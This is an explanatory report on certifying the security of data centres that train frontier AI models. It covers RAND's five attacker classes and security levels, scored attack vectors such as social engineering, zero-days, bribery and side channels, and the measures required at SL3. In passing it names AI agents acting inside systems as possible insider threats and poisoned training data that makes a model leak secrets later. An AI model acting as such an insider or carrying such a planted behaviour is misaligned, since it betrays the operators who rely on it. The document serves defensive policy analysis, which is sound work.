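# Certifying the security of data centres that train frontier AI models: individual review or fixed tiers of attacker

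## What is guarded, and what a security certificate says

A frontier AI model is one that matches or beats the best models of its day. Companies train these models in very large, purpose-built data centres, which contain files that attackers may want to steal and machinery they may want to damage. Potential attackers range from lone criminals to the intelligence services of the leading cyber powers, and defences that stop a lone criminal may barely slow an intelligence service. Certification, in which a named body formally states that a site meets stated security requirements, is one way for outsiders to learn which attackers the site can withstand.

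In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Guo and Tomlinson (2026) found no settled standards or guidelines written specifically for AI data centres. A government that wants to certify these sites can choose between two designs. In case-by-case certification, an official judges one site for one use, based on the site's own plan and threat assessment. In pre-certified tiers, a standards body publishes levels with fixed requirements, and a site earns its level before anyone proposes a particular training run there.

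### Inside a training site

Microsoft's *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter* (2025) describes one of the company's sites, the Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, which covers 315 acres and has three huge buildings. The campus has hundreds of thousands of accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic of training, with 72 in each rack. One network connects all the racks, so the whole cluster can work on a single model as if it were one computer.

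The network connecting the accelerators is hard to defend. Conventional data-centre security mainly inspects traffic entering or leaving the data centre, but in a training cluster the heavy traffic runs between accelerators. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) notes that the accelerator network has no points where a security tool could inspect that traffic.

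The storage building at Fairwater is five football fields long. Storage at a training site holds the training data and checkpoints, which are saved copies of the partly trained model. Operators need checkpoints to resume training after a hardware failure. Guo and Tomlinson note that hardware at this scale fails daily and sometimes hourly, and one failed machine can halt a run of several weeks. Because a checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model, attackers have something to steal well before training ends.

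Administrators manage all this through a separate management network. Each server has a small extra processor, the baseboard management controller, which lets them remotely restart the machine, monitor its temperature or replace its firmware, independently of the main operating system. An attacker who takes over a controller gets the same powers. Malicious code in the controller can survive reinstalling the operating system and even replacing the disk. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that a compromise of the management network can cascade across the cluster.

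Researchers and administrators log in through an access zone, where data also enters and leaves. Guo and Tomlinson count employees, contractors and administrators among the possible insider threats, along with AI agents, which now act inside the systems with some autonomy. Builders also have access to the site. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* reports that about 3,000 workers were on site at OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, in July 2025, and notes that vetting so many people from so many firms is hard.

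Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest site running in November 2026, Anthropic and Amazon's at New Carlisle, could supply its computers with about 1,037 megawatts. The city of San Diego draws about 800 on average. The chillers that remove the resulting heat stand outdoors, where satellites can see them, so keeping the location secret is no defence. Plans for one Anthropic site include 238 diesel generators for backup, whereas Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) explains that the company's Fairwater site in Atlanta relies on a dependable grid connection and omits on-site generation for its accelerators. The same document describes dedicated fibre links that let Atlanta and Wisconsin work together, so it isn't obvious where one site ends.

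### What an attacker could want

The most obvious target for theft is the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs and needs only two things to run the stolen model: computing power, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words), and the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal. The developer's usage limits and monitoring do not apply to the stolen copy.

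The developer also cannot get stolen weights back. Theft of a file leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice it. The developer cannot shut down a copy on someone else's machines, and each further copy costs almost nothing. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had "irreversibly leaked"; its notes refer to Meta's language model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024. A fine after the theft may change the next operator's behaviour, but it does not recover the weights, so certification has to come before the weights exist.

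The size of model weights helps the defender. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes that weights run to terabytes, so nobody can memorise them or read them out over the telephone, and smuggling them through a network is either slow or likely to be noticed. A site can exploit this by capping the rate at which data may leave.

The methods used to train a model can be explained in a conversation or a few lines of code, and they are very valuable. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given performance about every eight months. Because these methods are kept in documents, chat channels and researchers' heads, mostly far from the data centre, a certificate for the building can give considerable assurance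 about the security of the weights but little about that of the methods.

An attacker might also want to sabotage a data centre. They could corrupt the model by poisoning the training data, or by altering a checkpoint so that training continues from a damaged copy. This could be hard to distinguish from an accidental fault, because some defective chips make arithmetic errors without warning even when nobody has tampered with them. A cruder attack would knock out power or cooling. The report covered in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* predicts that China would then delay the parts needed for repair, since it makes many of them. That forecast is speculative, but data centres do depend on Chinese components, a concern IAPS also raises. Defences against theft do not necessarily protect against sabotage; a cap on outgoing data, for example, does not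 protect the power supply.

### The parts of a certificate

So the bare statement that a site "is secure" tells a reader very little. A useful certificate might read something like this (the example is imaginary):

> The Agency certifies that buildings 1 to 3 of the Example campus meet Tier 3 of the Standard, which is meant to prevent theft of model weights and checkpoints by a criminal group with several months and a limited budget. The finding is based on a review of documents, interviews with staff and a four-week attempt to break in. The certificate expires after two years, or earlier if the operator adds a building or redesigns the network.

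A security certificate has six parts: the asset, the attacker, the requirements, the evidence, the issuing body and the period of validity. Each can go wrong separately.

A security certificate needs to define what is being guarded. If a training run spans Wisconsin and Atlanta, a certificate for Wisconsin covers only one of the two sites. The speaker in *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that some weights have also been kept outside data centres, on researchers' laptops, but expected this to become less common. Standards are also limited in scope. Guo and Tomlinson deal only with the computing environment and leave the perimeter, the building, power and cooling, the supply chain and personnel to a companion effort, so an operator could follow such a document fully and still have an insecure perimeter. The security level needed also depends on the kind of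 asset. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a developer might reasonably aim for the fourth of RAND's five security levels for its weights and only the second for its methods.

A security certificate that names the attacker shows readers the limit of the protection it promises. It can use RAND's five classes of attacker, which range from amateurs to the top-priority operations of leading states. The individual security requirements, called controls, then follow as a list. One control might require two people to approve any copying of the weights beforehand.

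An assessor, the person or firm that checks the site, collects evidence that the controls exist and work. This evidence gets scarcer as the assumed attacker gets stronger. The experts whom RAND interviewed agreed far more about the capabilities of weaker attackers than about those of states, and many of the national security experts among them said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. An assessor can hire people to imitate a criminal gang, but imitating a foreign intelligence service is much harder, so a certificate of security against one will rest more on argument and less on testing.

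A security certificate has to come from a body outside the operator that can refuse to issue it. An operator's own declaration may be honest, but it is only an advertisement until such a body has inspected the site.

The validity period may be the hardest part of a certificate to get right for AI. Guo and Tomlinson complain that traditional audits capture a snapshot, while the models, data and software in AI data centres change constantly. The buildings change too. Epoch AI expects New Carlisle to grow from about 1,037 megawatts to 1,925 by 2028, so a two-year certificate issued today would eventually describe only roughly half the site.

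### Two choices that people often confuse

Arguments about security tiers tend to run two questions together: what the tiers measure, and how a site gets approval.

Security tiers can measure the harm a breach would do or the capability of the attacker. FedRAMP, the US government's scheme for approving cloud services, measures harm, and its "High" level covers systems where a breach would do severe or catastrophic damage. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has proposed adapting that level, among others, for federally assisted AI sites (IFP, 2025). *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, would also grade AI by hazard, following the model of nuclear hazard categories and laboratory biosafety levels. RAND's tiers instead measure the attacker's capability, which FedRAMP's levels leave out, but they don't measure how much damage a break-in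 would do.

The two scales can rank the same pair of sites differently. One site might hold a model that could help someone make a pathogen, and another a model that is commercially valuable but not especially dangerous. A terrorist group with modest hacking skills may want the first model, and a foreign intelligence service may badly want the second. A harm scale would rank the first site higher, but a scale based on the most likely attacker may well rank the second higher. A regulator can also combine the scales, using the harm a model could do to set which attacker its site must be able to stop. RAND's suggestion that future security measures could depend on each model's assessed risk is compatible with this.

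The second question, about approval, is independent of the first. Schemes exist in all four combinations, though not all of them certify sites. Several come from the nuclear and chemical sectors, which a later RAND study also examined for lessons on how to make AI developers comply with security standards.

| | An official approves each site's own plan | The applicant qualifies for a published tier |
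|---|---|---|
| **Levels set by the attacker's resources** | US nuclear power plants: regulators fix the adversary, and each plant submits its own security plan | Common Criteria, an international scheme that rates IT products partly by the effort an attack would take; for AI sites, drafts only |
| **Levels set by the harm of a breach** | US chemical plants under the anti-terrorism standards that lapsed in 2023 | FedRAMP High, for cloud services |

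Some schemes do not fit neatly into one cell of the grid. An agency official still signs a FedRAMP authorisation, but against a fixed list of controls, and the chemical law later gained a second, pre-set route. The top right cell matters most for AI, but it contains no scheme in force for whole sites. Work on filling it has begun. The agenda of a July workshop at NIST (2026) lists a talk on a RAND standard for security level 3 and another on a set of added controls for level 5, the level meant to stop the strongest states.

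### The case for each design

Individual review lets officials fit the requirements to the site. A fixed rule that every certified site must have backup generators would place a heavy burden on Microsoft's Atlanta campus, although a power cut there does not by itself help anyone copy the weights. An official reviewing that campus could ask what harm an outage would do and perhaps accept frequent checkpoints instead of generators. The same official could drop requirements for a public-facing gateway at a site that only trains models, or demand extra protection for a long-distance link that most sites lack. Officials can also act on intelligence about a threat to one particular operator, which no government would print in a public standard.

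Individual review is slow, and operators can't know the outcome in advance. Abilene's schedule allowed about two years for construction, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reportedly put up its first Colossus cluster in 122 days, according to Epoch AI. A year-long review would have taken about three times as long as building that cluster. Delay would matter less if operators could predict the outcome, but a judgement made on one site's merits is only a rough guide for the next applicant. An operator that guesses wrong may have to add security to a finished data centre, which IAPS notes is harder and more expensive than building it in from the start.

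Published tiers answer this complaint. Architects can read the requirements before construction starts, and outsiders can compare two sites at the same tier without seeing confidential plans. IAPS argues that a standard would let companies credibly signal their security to investors, insurers and customers, and let governments write it into procurement and export rules. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, operators currently lack such a standard, so they either treat a training site like any other data centre or improvise their own controls, with no consistent way to show that these work.

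Fixed tiers may let an operator comply on paper without being secure. If the list of requirements is published, both the operator and attackers can learn what the assessor will check. RAND lists 38 ways of getting at model weights, warns that strong protection against one kind does not protect against the rest, and assumes that capable attackers know others that are not listed. A site could pass a check on every listed method and still be breached by another. Individual review can fail in the same way, because the official also relies largely on documents the operator wrote.

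## RAND's five classes of attacker and five security levels

The drafts for levels 3 and 5 on the NIST workshop's agenda both take their numbering from a RAND report. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) sorted attacks into five classes and matched each class with a level of defence. They wanted to give AI companies and policymakers a shared vocabulary. They said explicitly that the levels were not meant to serve as a standard, but others are now basing standards on them.

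### Five sizes of attack

The classes run from OC1 to OC5 (OC stands for operational capacity). Each definition describes roughly the largest operation that still belongs in the class.

| Class | People and skill | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and prior access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OC1**: amateurs | One person with limited professional experience in security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
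| **OC2**: professional opportunists | One broadly capable security professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure; no access to the target |
| **OC3**: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with much less skill and money | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access to the target; an insider already has significant access |
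| **OC4**: standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100 people with experience in hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and so on | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, plus state resources such as legal cover and interception of communications |
| **OC5**: top-priority operations by the strongest cyber powers | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of what is public | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades, plus the same state resources |

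The attacker's resources define each class, and the names are only examples. The budget rises tenfold from the first class to the second, a hundredfold to the third, tenfold to the fourth and a hundredfold to the fifth.

The five classes grade individual operations rather than the organisations that run them. A low-priority operation by a capable hacking group counts as OC2, and an intelligence service might run an OC4 operation against one company and an OC5 operation against another. Nevo and colleagues estimate that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but reserve OC5 for a handful of targets. A certificate can therefore promise at most to keep out operations of a certain size, not a named country. Someone still has to guess how much that country would spend on attacking the site.

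OC3 awkwardly combines two kinds of attacker. A criminal gang has money, skill and tools but no inside access, whereas a disgruntled senior researcher has a login but may have no hacking skill. RAND's team put them in one class because a robust defence against either costs about the same. The two defences only partly overlap, so level 3 includes the measures for both.

The budget column also understates what states can do. Security people often estimate what an attack would cost, for instance $500,000 to buy or develop a way to take over the Chrome browser. Nevo and colleagues warn that such estimates are misleading for states, which keep a stock of these tools and can reuse them at much lower cost. Much of what an OC4 team uses therefore doesn't come out of its budget, so a team with ten times the budget of a criminal gang can do far more than ten gangs could.

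### From classes to levels

RAND defines the security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class of attacker a system can resist. An SL1 system can "likely thwart" amateurs, an SL3 system crime syndicates or insiders, and an SL4 system most standard operations by the leading cyber powers. The wording is weaker for SL5, where RAND asks only for a plausible claim that the system would stop most of the strongest states' top-priority operations, so even reaching this level does not guarantee that a site could stop all of them.

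Each level also has a benchmark, a list of measures that RAND's team estimated to be the minimum for reaching that outcome. The lists are cumulative. SL1 includes multifactor authentication, access logs and commercial security products. SL2 adds storing weights only on servers, guarding the data centre, getting outside security reviews and paying people who report flaws. It does not address insiders, whom RAND's team calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. SL3 adds measures against insiders, SL4 ends reliance on ordinary software and hardware at the most critical points, and SL5 moves the weights onto a completely isolated network, except when the model is in production use.

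The definition of SL3 is about what would happen if a criminal gang attacked, whereas the benchmark is a list of measures that an assessor can check. Whether a site that has done everything on the list could stop the gang depends on how good the list is, which depends on how the team drew it up.

The benchmarks call for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A state with many secret tools can get through several layers, so adding more surely helps. But the doubling looks like a judgement about how cautious to be rather than an experimental result.

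### How the team scored the attacks

The main evidence is interviews with 32 experts. According to RAND, six were national security officials specialising in information security, six came from the security industry, and fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. Four were independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and two specialised in insider threats. The team also read academic papers, commercial security reports, government documents and press coverage.

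From these sources they compiled 38 attack vectors, meaning distinct techniques that bring a thief closer to the weights. A vector could get onto the list in three ways: the team found a successful real-world case, most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or several experts vouched for cases that were not public. The vectors fall into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
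- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the main security system altogether
- attacks specific to AI
- unusual access to data or networks, such as wiretaps
- unauthorised physical access
- supply chain attacks
- human intelligence, such as bribery and extortion

Only the first four categories, which contain 15 attack vectors in total, cover conventional digital security. The largest category is physical access, with seven vectors, including armed break-in and military takeover.

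The team then gave each vector a score from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance that a single operation succeeds, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80%, and 5 means more than 80%. Here are eight of the 38 rows, with a count across all 38 at the bottom.

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (tricking staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
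| Finding and using a single zero-day | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Holding a large stock of zero-days | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing an agent as a job candidate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Getting into a network behind an air gap | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Side-channel attacks, including leaked emanations | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
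| **Vectors scoring above 1, out of 38** | **10** | **15** | **29** | **37** | **38** |

The top row gives even an amateur about a 50% chance of tricking an employee in a way that helps to steal the weights, and a criminal gang a chance of more than 80%. Even a modest certificate therefore has to deal with social engineering.

A zero-day is a software flaw that the vendor doesn't yet know about, so no patch exists. OC2 attackers have a 20–40% chance of finding and using one, and OC3 attackers have a 60–80% chance. Money may partly explain the difference. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give market prices of $10,000 to $2.5 million for a single zero-day, so even the cheapest could use up an OC2 attacker's entire budget. OC3 attackers score only 2 for having a large stock of zero-days, while OC4 attackers score 4. A defender facing a state therefore has to assume that several of the products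 it uses have undisclosed flaws.

Bribery has the sharpest jump in the table, from 1 at OC2 to 4 at OC3. Placing an agent as a job candidate stays at 1 for a gang, then rises to 3 for a standard state operation and 5 for a top-priority one. This makes sense because it takes years to train someone who can win a sensitive job at an AI company on merit.

An air gap, meaning no network connection to the outside world, is a fairly effective defence. A standard state operation has only a 20–40% chance of getting across it, although a top-priority one has a 60–80% chance. Side-channel attacks, which read signals leaking from equipment, such as radio emissions or sound, score no higher than 3 even for the strongest states.

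The biggest step in the bottom row is from OC2 to OC3, where the number of vectors that give attackers a better than 20% chance of success rises from 15 to 29. OC4 adds only eight more. The main change at OC4 is that attacks work more often. Nine vectors get the top score of 5, up from two at OC3, and 20 do at OC5.

(The authors' own count of attacks that only states can carry out wobbles a little. They say eight in the main text and "about a dozen" in the summary, while their table has nine. The difference between eight and nine may just be military takeover, which is out of reach even for OC4.)

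The team then used the scores to help decide which measures belong in each benchmark. Generally, defences against an attack vector start at the lowest level whose attacker scores above 1 for it. Social engineering scores 3 for amateurs, so basic defences start at SL1. Bribery first scores above 1 at OC3, so programmes to detect insiders start at SL3. Leaked emanations first score above 1 at OC4, so shielding against them starts at SL4. The team also considered how measures interact and how much redundancy a system needs, and revised the lists over several rounds with the experts.

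### What the scores leave out

RAND defined the table's scores narrowly, and they do not forecast how often each class of attacker would get the weights from a well-defended site.

The imagined victim is an average technology company with roughly SL1 security. The only exception is for attacks on a particular defence, which make sense only if the victim has that defence, so the air-gap row assumes an air gap. The 4 for bribery at OC3 is therefore the chance against a company without a serious insider-threat programme. A certifier would want the chance against a company that has adopted the SL3 benchmark, but the table has no column for it.

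An attack also counts as a "success" if it only brings the thief closer to the weights. A complete theft usually takes several steps, so its probability could be well below the score for any one step. But a capable attacker can choose among dozens of vectors and try again after a failure. Without knowing how the steps combine, nobody can turn the table into an overall probability of theft.

The scores also reflect whether the attacker would be willing to go ahead, given the cost and risk. Military takeover probably scores low partly because invading a country to steal a model would be extreme, not because it would be technically difficult. A political change could therefore raise that score even if the technology stayed the same. The team also mostly assumed that the attacker was a foreign state working in secret. A company would have a much harder time than the table implies if its own government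 were prepared to use its powers against it, which matters for any scheme that certifies sites in more than one country.

An attack with a score of 1 can still succeed, because the rule for building the benchmarks treats any chance up to 20% as infeasible for that class. If five attackers independently try an attack with a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 67%. RAND points out that repeated attempts raise the odds, but its scores and levels describe a single operation. A site that many groups want to steal from therefore needs more protection than its class of attacker alone would suggest.

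### What the authors claimed for their levels

Nevo and colleagues call the benchmarks preliminary and say that they "roughly achieve" the security levels. They describe the benchmarks as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and want them to inform a security team's decisions rather than replace the team's judgement.

*Securing AI Model Weights* also discusses whether security requirements should be flexible or fixed, which is close to the choice between individual review and published tiers. General frameworks for digital security have moved in recent years from set levels towards letting each organisation define its own requirements. That makes it easier to fit security to the organisation, but different organisations can then reach very different views of what it takes to stop the same attacker. The report says this may be fine when a company is risking only its own money,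 but is a problem when a breach would hurt everyone else. Fixed lists, however, can draw attention away from what a particular organisation needs. The report puts its own benchmarks closer to the fixed end, while accepting that an organisation may reach the same goal in a slightly different way. An assessor who took the same approach would need some discretion to accept substitutes, even within a system of published tiers.

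The experts agreed less about the benchmarks for higher security levels. They largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but argued over details of SL3, which some wanted a bit stricter and others a bit looser. Their disagreement about SL4 and SL5 was more basic. Some thought that the SL3 benchmark would already stop every attacker, and others that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. If either view is right, SL4 and SL5 are badly calibrated. The most controversial measures were those that would greatly reduce productivity. Some experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to perhaps the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

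RAND (2024) judged that nobody could achieve SL5 at the time. Defending a model connected to the internet against the most capable attackers was not feasible, and developing and deploying the missing measures might take, for example, five years. The team had avoided measures that needed novel research, so the obstacle was mostly engineering, and they expected companies to need help from the national security community. Some of the same people later wrote an essay for IFP proposing a national sprint towards SL5, which suggests that they didn't expect companies to get there on their own. If a government had made SL5 a condition of training, it would have effectively banned training, at least at first.

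### Could a certificate rest on this scale?

The attacker definitions are the most useful part for a certifier, because a certificate can print them. OC3, for example, is defined as ten experienced professionals with several months and $1 million. But RAND itself describes the classes as points on a continuum, and some attackers fall between them. An operation with 30 people and $3 million is too big for OC3 and much smaller than the largest OC4 operation. An SL3 certificate doesn't cover it, and the site may or may not stop it. This is tolerable if the certificate prints the numbers, but printing only "SL3" is misleading, because readers will probably assume that the site stops all criminals and that only states can get in.

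Combining people, skill, time, money and access into one number also hides some differences between attackers. For each vector, the OC3 score describes whichever OC3 attacker is best at it. Some of the high scores come from the gang and others from the insider, so no real attacker matches the whole column. A site might be excellent against gangs and poor against its own staff. Under a single grade, it would either fail outright or pass with the weakness hidden, but the customer could see what is wrong if the two results were stated separately.

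Averaging the experts' opinions is a bigger problem. The experts first gave estimates, then commented on the team's tentative scores and discussed them at workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the vectors, so a typical score probably rests on far fewer than 32 opinions. Because some experts gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, RAND describes the results as a conceptual "center of mass", not a mathematical average. This is a reasonable way to summarise what experts think, especially when so much of the evidence is secret. However, a score of 2 may differ from a score of 3 only because different experts commented. Opinions varied widely on side-channel attacks and large stocks of zero-days, two of the capabilities that most clearly separate states from gangs.

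The biggest gap is that no one has measured whether a site at a given level actually stops its class of attacker. To show with 95% confidence that an OC3 operation has less than a 20% chance of succeeding against a particular site, an assessor would need 14 hired teams in a row to fail. Thirteen would not be quite enough, because if the true chance were exactly 20%, they would all fail about 5.5% of the time, just above the 5% limit. At the top of the OC3 budget, 14 attempts would cost $14 million, which a large AI company could afford. The same test for OC4 would cost $140 million and take 1,400 person-years of work, and the hired teams still couldn't tap telephone networks or call on legal cover from a state. For OC5 it would cost $14 billion. Each test would also require the site to stay the same throughout, but AI data centres keep changing.

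For SL4 and SL5, certifiers could instead test parts of the defence separately, such as a cap on outgoing data, and then argue that the parts together provide the security the level requires.

Some of the benchmark entries would also need rewriting before anyone could inspect a site against them. The SL4 overview lists "increased guarding" and a security team with more capacity, both relative to SL3, and "significant investment in advanced security systems", where "significant" is too vague for an assessor to pass or fail a site on. Other entries refer to existing requirements that an assessor could use, such as the FedRAMP High controls at SL4.

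The benchmarks also cover more than a training site, because they apply to a whole AI company. They cover five environments: training, research on trained models, internal use, public access over the internet, and copies that another organisation runs on its own premises. SL2 includes rules for remote work and SL4 includes vetting of investors, and the landlord of a data centre controls neither. A standard for sites would have to divide the benchmarks between the company that runs the building and the company that trains the model, and somebody would have to check that none was left out.

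The classes will also go out of date. RAND's 2024 scores describe what attackers could do at the time, and RAND marked seven vectors as liable to change very fast: social engineering, password cracking and all five attacks specific to AI. According to the essay for IFP, AI models will also increasingly help attackers with few resources. If one person with a good model can do the work of ten professionals, an operation still classed as OC2 can do what used to take OC3. A site's certificate would then no longer be true, even though its wording and the site's security measures hadn't changed. A body that certifies by attacker class would need to review the scores regularly, probably more often than it renews the certificates.

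### Methods kept in documents and heads

RAND extended the scale in July 2026 to cover the methods behind AI models, which it calls algorithmic insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the five attacker classes and added five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5. An organisation first has to meet a suitable security level for its weights, then add the insight measures.

They list 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories and count six of them as new. Four concern watching and listening: surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, looking over someone's shoulder, and drawing secrets out of people in friendly conversation. The other two are former employees, and poisoned training data that makes a model leak secrets later. (The remaining 38 are not quite the original 38. Password cracking has dropped out, for example, and seduction has come in.)

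The evidence is similar to that of 2024, but comes from a smaller group. Twenty experts took part in or around a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, half of them in person, and the team held longer interviews with eight experts. The participants also rated the defences this time, not just the attacks, and the team compared the two sets of ratings to find levels that looked too weak or too strong. This is an improvement because the experts at least considered whether the defences would work, but the ratings still measure only what experts believe. The new benchmarks come with the same warning that they are not a standard or a compliance checklist.

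The levels mostly work by compartmentalisation, dividing up knowledge so that few people have all of it. At ISL2 this is just a habit of sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it. ISL3 adds formal compartments with code words, access lists and separate confidentiality agreements. At ISL4 each compartment has its own encryption keys, and staff face travel rules and screening when they leave secure rooms. At ISL5 people in the most sensitive compartments work in only one of them, nobody works on insights remotely, and staff might have to live on site.

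A cap on outgoing data protects a model's weights much better than the methods used to train it. If a site lets out no more than one megabyte per second, a thief would need nearly twelve days to copy one terabyte of weights through that connection, which gives the defenders time to notice. Five kilobytes of notes on how to train the model would get out in five milliseconds.

An attacker doesn't always need skill to steal methods. The participants rated several routes as feasible even for OC1, including exposed passwords, social engineering and former employees. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also cite a 2016 experiment in which hired testers tried to read sensitive information off screens and desks at 46 companies in eight countries. They succeeded in 91% of attempts, and about half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes. The figure doesn't carry over directly to AI laboratories because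 the testers visited ordinary offices, but AI researchers also work in shared offices, at home and at conferences.

Some participants with a background in traditional cybersecurity doubted that soundproof rooms and shielding against emanations were worth the money, but most of those from the intelligence world thought them essential for defending against states. The intelligence participants may know of attacks that the others don't, but outsiders can't check this.

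A site certificate can still cover the copies of code and training settings stored on the site's own machines. To cover the rest, a certifier would have to examine the whole company, including its offices, chat channels, laptops, hiring and travel. Even then, the certificate would not cover former employees, who take what they know to their next job.

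## Guarding a training site against moderate-effort attackers

RAND's third security level, SL3, is meant to stop a criminal group or an insider (OC3). In May 2025 Lisa Thiergart, the speaker in *Security*, guessed that most frontier AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, a few had started on SL4, and some were much further behind. No company had confirmed this publicly.

### What SL3 requires

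SL3 begins by cutting the number of copies of the weights, because a thief needs only the worst-guarded one. At SL2, researchers may copy the weights to another server on the company network as long as they protect the copy. Under RAND's SL3 benchmark, the weights stay in a few centrally managed places, perhaps one each for training, research and production. The company doesn't use the machines that hold the weights for less sensitive work or share those machines with other companies. Several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, must approve each new full copy.

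Even authorised users cannot read the weights directly. RAND suggests three ways for them to work:

- **Reviewed functions.** Users can call only functions that the security team has checked. For ordinary use of the model, text goes in and text comes out.
- **Limited output.** Users can run any code they like on the weights, but the machine releases very little data, for example less than 1% of the weights' size per year.
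- **An isolated room.** Users work freely on a computer with no outside connections, and guards stop storage devices from entering or leaving.

Reviewing functions is hard because the reviewer has to work out what each function would reveal over billions of calls, not just one. For example, a user could copy the whole model by repeatedly calling a function that returns one weight at a time.

RAND's numbers for limited output also need revising. It suggests a quota of one gigabyte a month per researcher and a cap on accounts, for example 50. Fifty accounts could take out 600 gigabytes a year, which is 60% of a one-terabyte model and far above the 1% in the same passage. An assessor would need a single limit on the group's combined output.

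Many popular tools for debugging models or studying their internals require full access to the weights, so they fit none of the three options. Researchers at an SL3 company would have to rebuild these tools, use them only in the isolated room, or give them up.

SL3 also limits how many people have access to the weights. At most 100 may run their own code under an output limit, 50 may work with the weights in an isolated room, and 20 may make copies. Nobody has permanent access. Two people must approve any change to sensitive code, so an attacker who steals one employee's password still needs a second person's approval. Security staff also review sensitive actions before they take effect, which RAND admits may cause significant delays.

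Security staff check samples of the traffic by hand, while software looks for unusual volumes of data or unusually long connections. Staff also frequently compare the software that protects the weights with a read-only reference copy. A mismatch may come from a break-in or a mistake, and either needs fixing. Staff can also set up a honeypot, such as a set of fake weights on a poorly protected server. No employee has access to it, so anyone who opens the files sets off an alarm. Many of the experts RAND consulted think honeypots are ineffective.

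The measures against insiders include background checks for all employees and extensive screening every six months for those with access to the weights. The company also tells staff that it monitors their use of the weights, and trains them to report suspicious behaviour. RAND cites a US Defense Department report on employees convicted of taking data, which found that in almost 40% of cases people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. That is a good reason to make reporting easy, but it also suggests that nobody noticed anything in most cases, so the limits on access probably matter more.

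Physical access control is fairly conventional. Every path from a public area to the machines must pass at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints. Guards frequently sweep the premises for intruders, for example hourly, and staff routinely search for hidden devices, for example monthly. RAND wants the AI company or a high-end security firm to run all this, not the owner of the building. That could be awkward when a cloud company owns the building, operates the machines and employs the guards. A standard would have to specify whether such a company counts as a high-end security firm or as the landlord.

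SL3 also requires two independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if the other has failed completely. Elite outside testers get the system's design, source code and employee credentials, then attack each layer separately. This test comes closer than anything else in the SL3 benchmark to having a clear pass mark, because the system fails if either layer fails, even if the other would have stopped the attack.

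### What SL3 leaves out

RAND holds back several of the most expensive defences until SL4 or SL5.

| Defence | At SL3 | Held back until later |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on output | One option for some users | Hardware limits on every connection (SL4) |
| Isolation | One option for some users | Physically separate storage for every copy (SL4); a completely isolated network (SL5) |
| Trust in hardware | Reputable suppliers | Audits of the code inside all hardware (SL4) |
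| Phones and similar devices | Searches for unauthorised devices | No digital devices near the weights (SL4) |
| Leaked emanations | Nothing specific | Basic protection (SL4); advanced protection (SL5) |
| Security team | At least two dozen people or 5% of staff, whichever is more | About 100 people (SL4) |

RAND left out some of these because it thinks a criminal gang can't carry out the attack, most clearly in the case of leaked emanations. Others are difficult or disruptive. Separate storage for every copy may be impossible with a standard cloud service, and in 2024 hardware audits had a particularly large gap for graphics chips and network cards.

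Confidential computing, in which a processor keeps data encrypted in memory and runs only approved code on it, also first appears at SL4. The experts overwhelmingly favoured it, but in mid-2024 it was not ready for everyday use on AI chips, and the available versions did not resist physical attacks.

Unlike SL4, SL3 still relies on ordinary software at critical points. That is reasonable if the attacker has only one or two zero-days, because the same flaw is unlikely to defeat two independent layers. An attacker with dozens could probably get through both. The line between SL3 and SL4 therefore depends heavily on how many zero-days a criminal gang can obtain.

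### RAND's standard for SL3

RAND has since turned to writing a proper standard for this level. According to the agenda from NIST (2026), Jair Aguirre of RAND gave a talk called "RAND SL3 Standard" at a NIST workshop on 22 July. NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* (2026) describes the workshop as a place to hear from the community and discuss future directions, so the talk didn't make the document a NIST standard.

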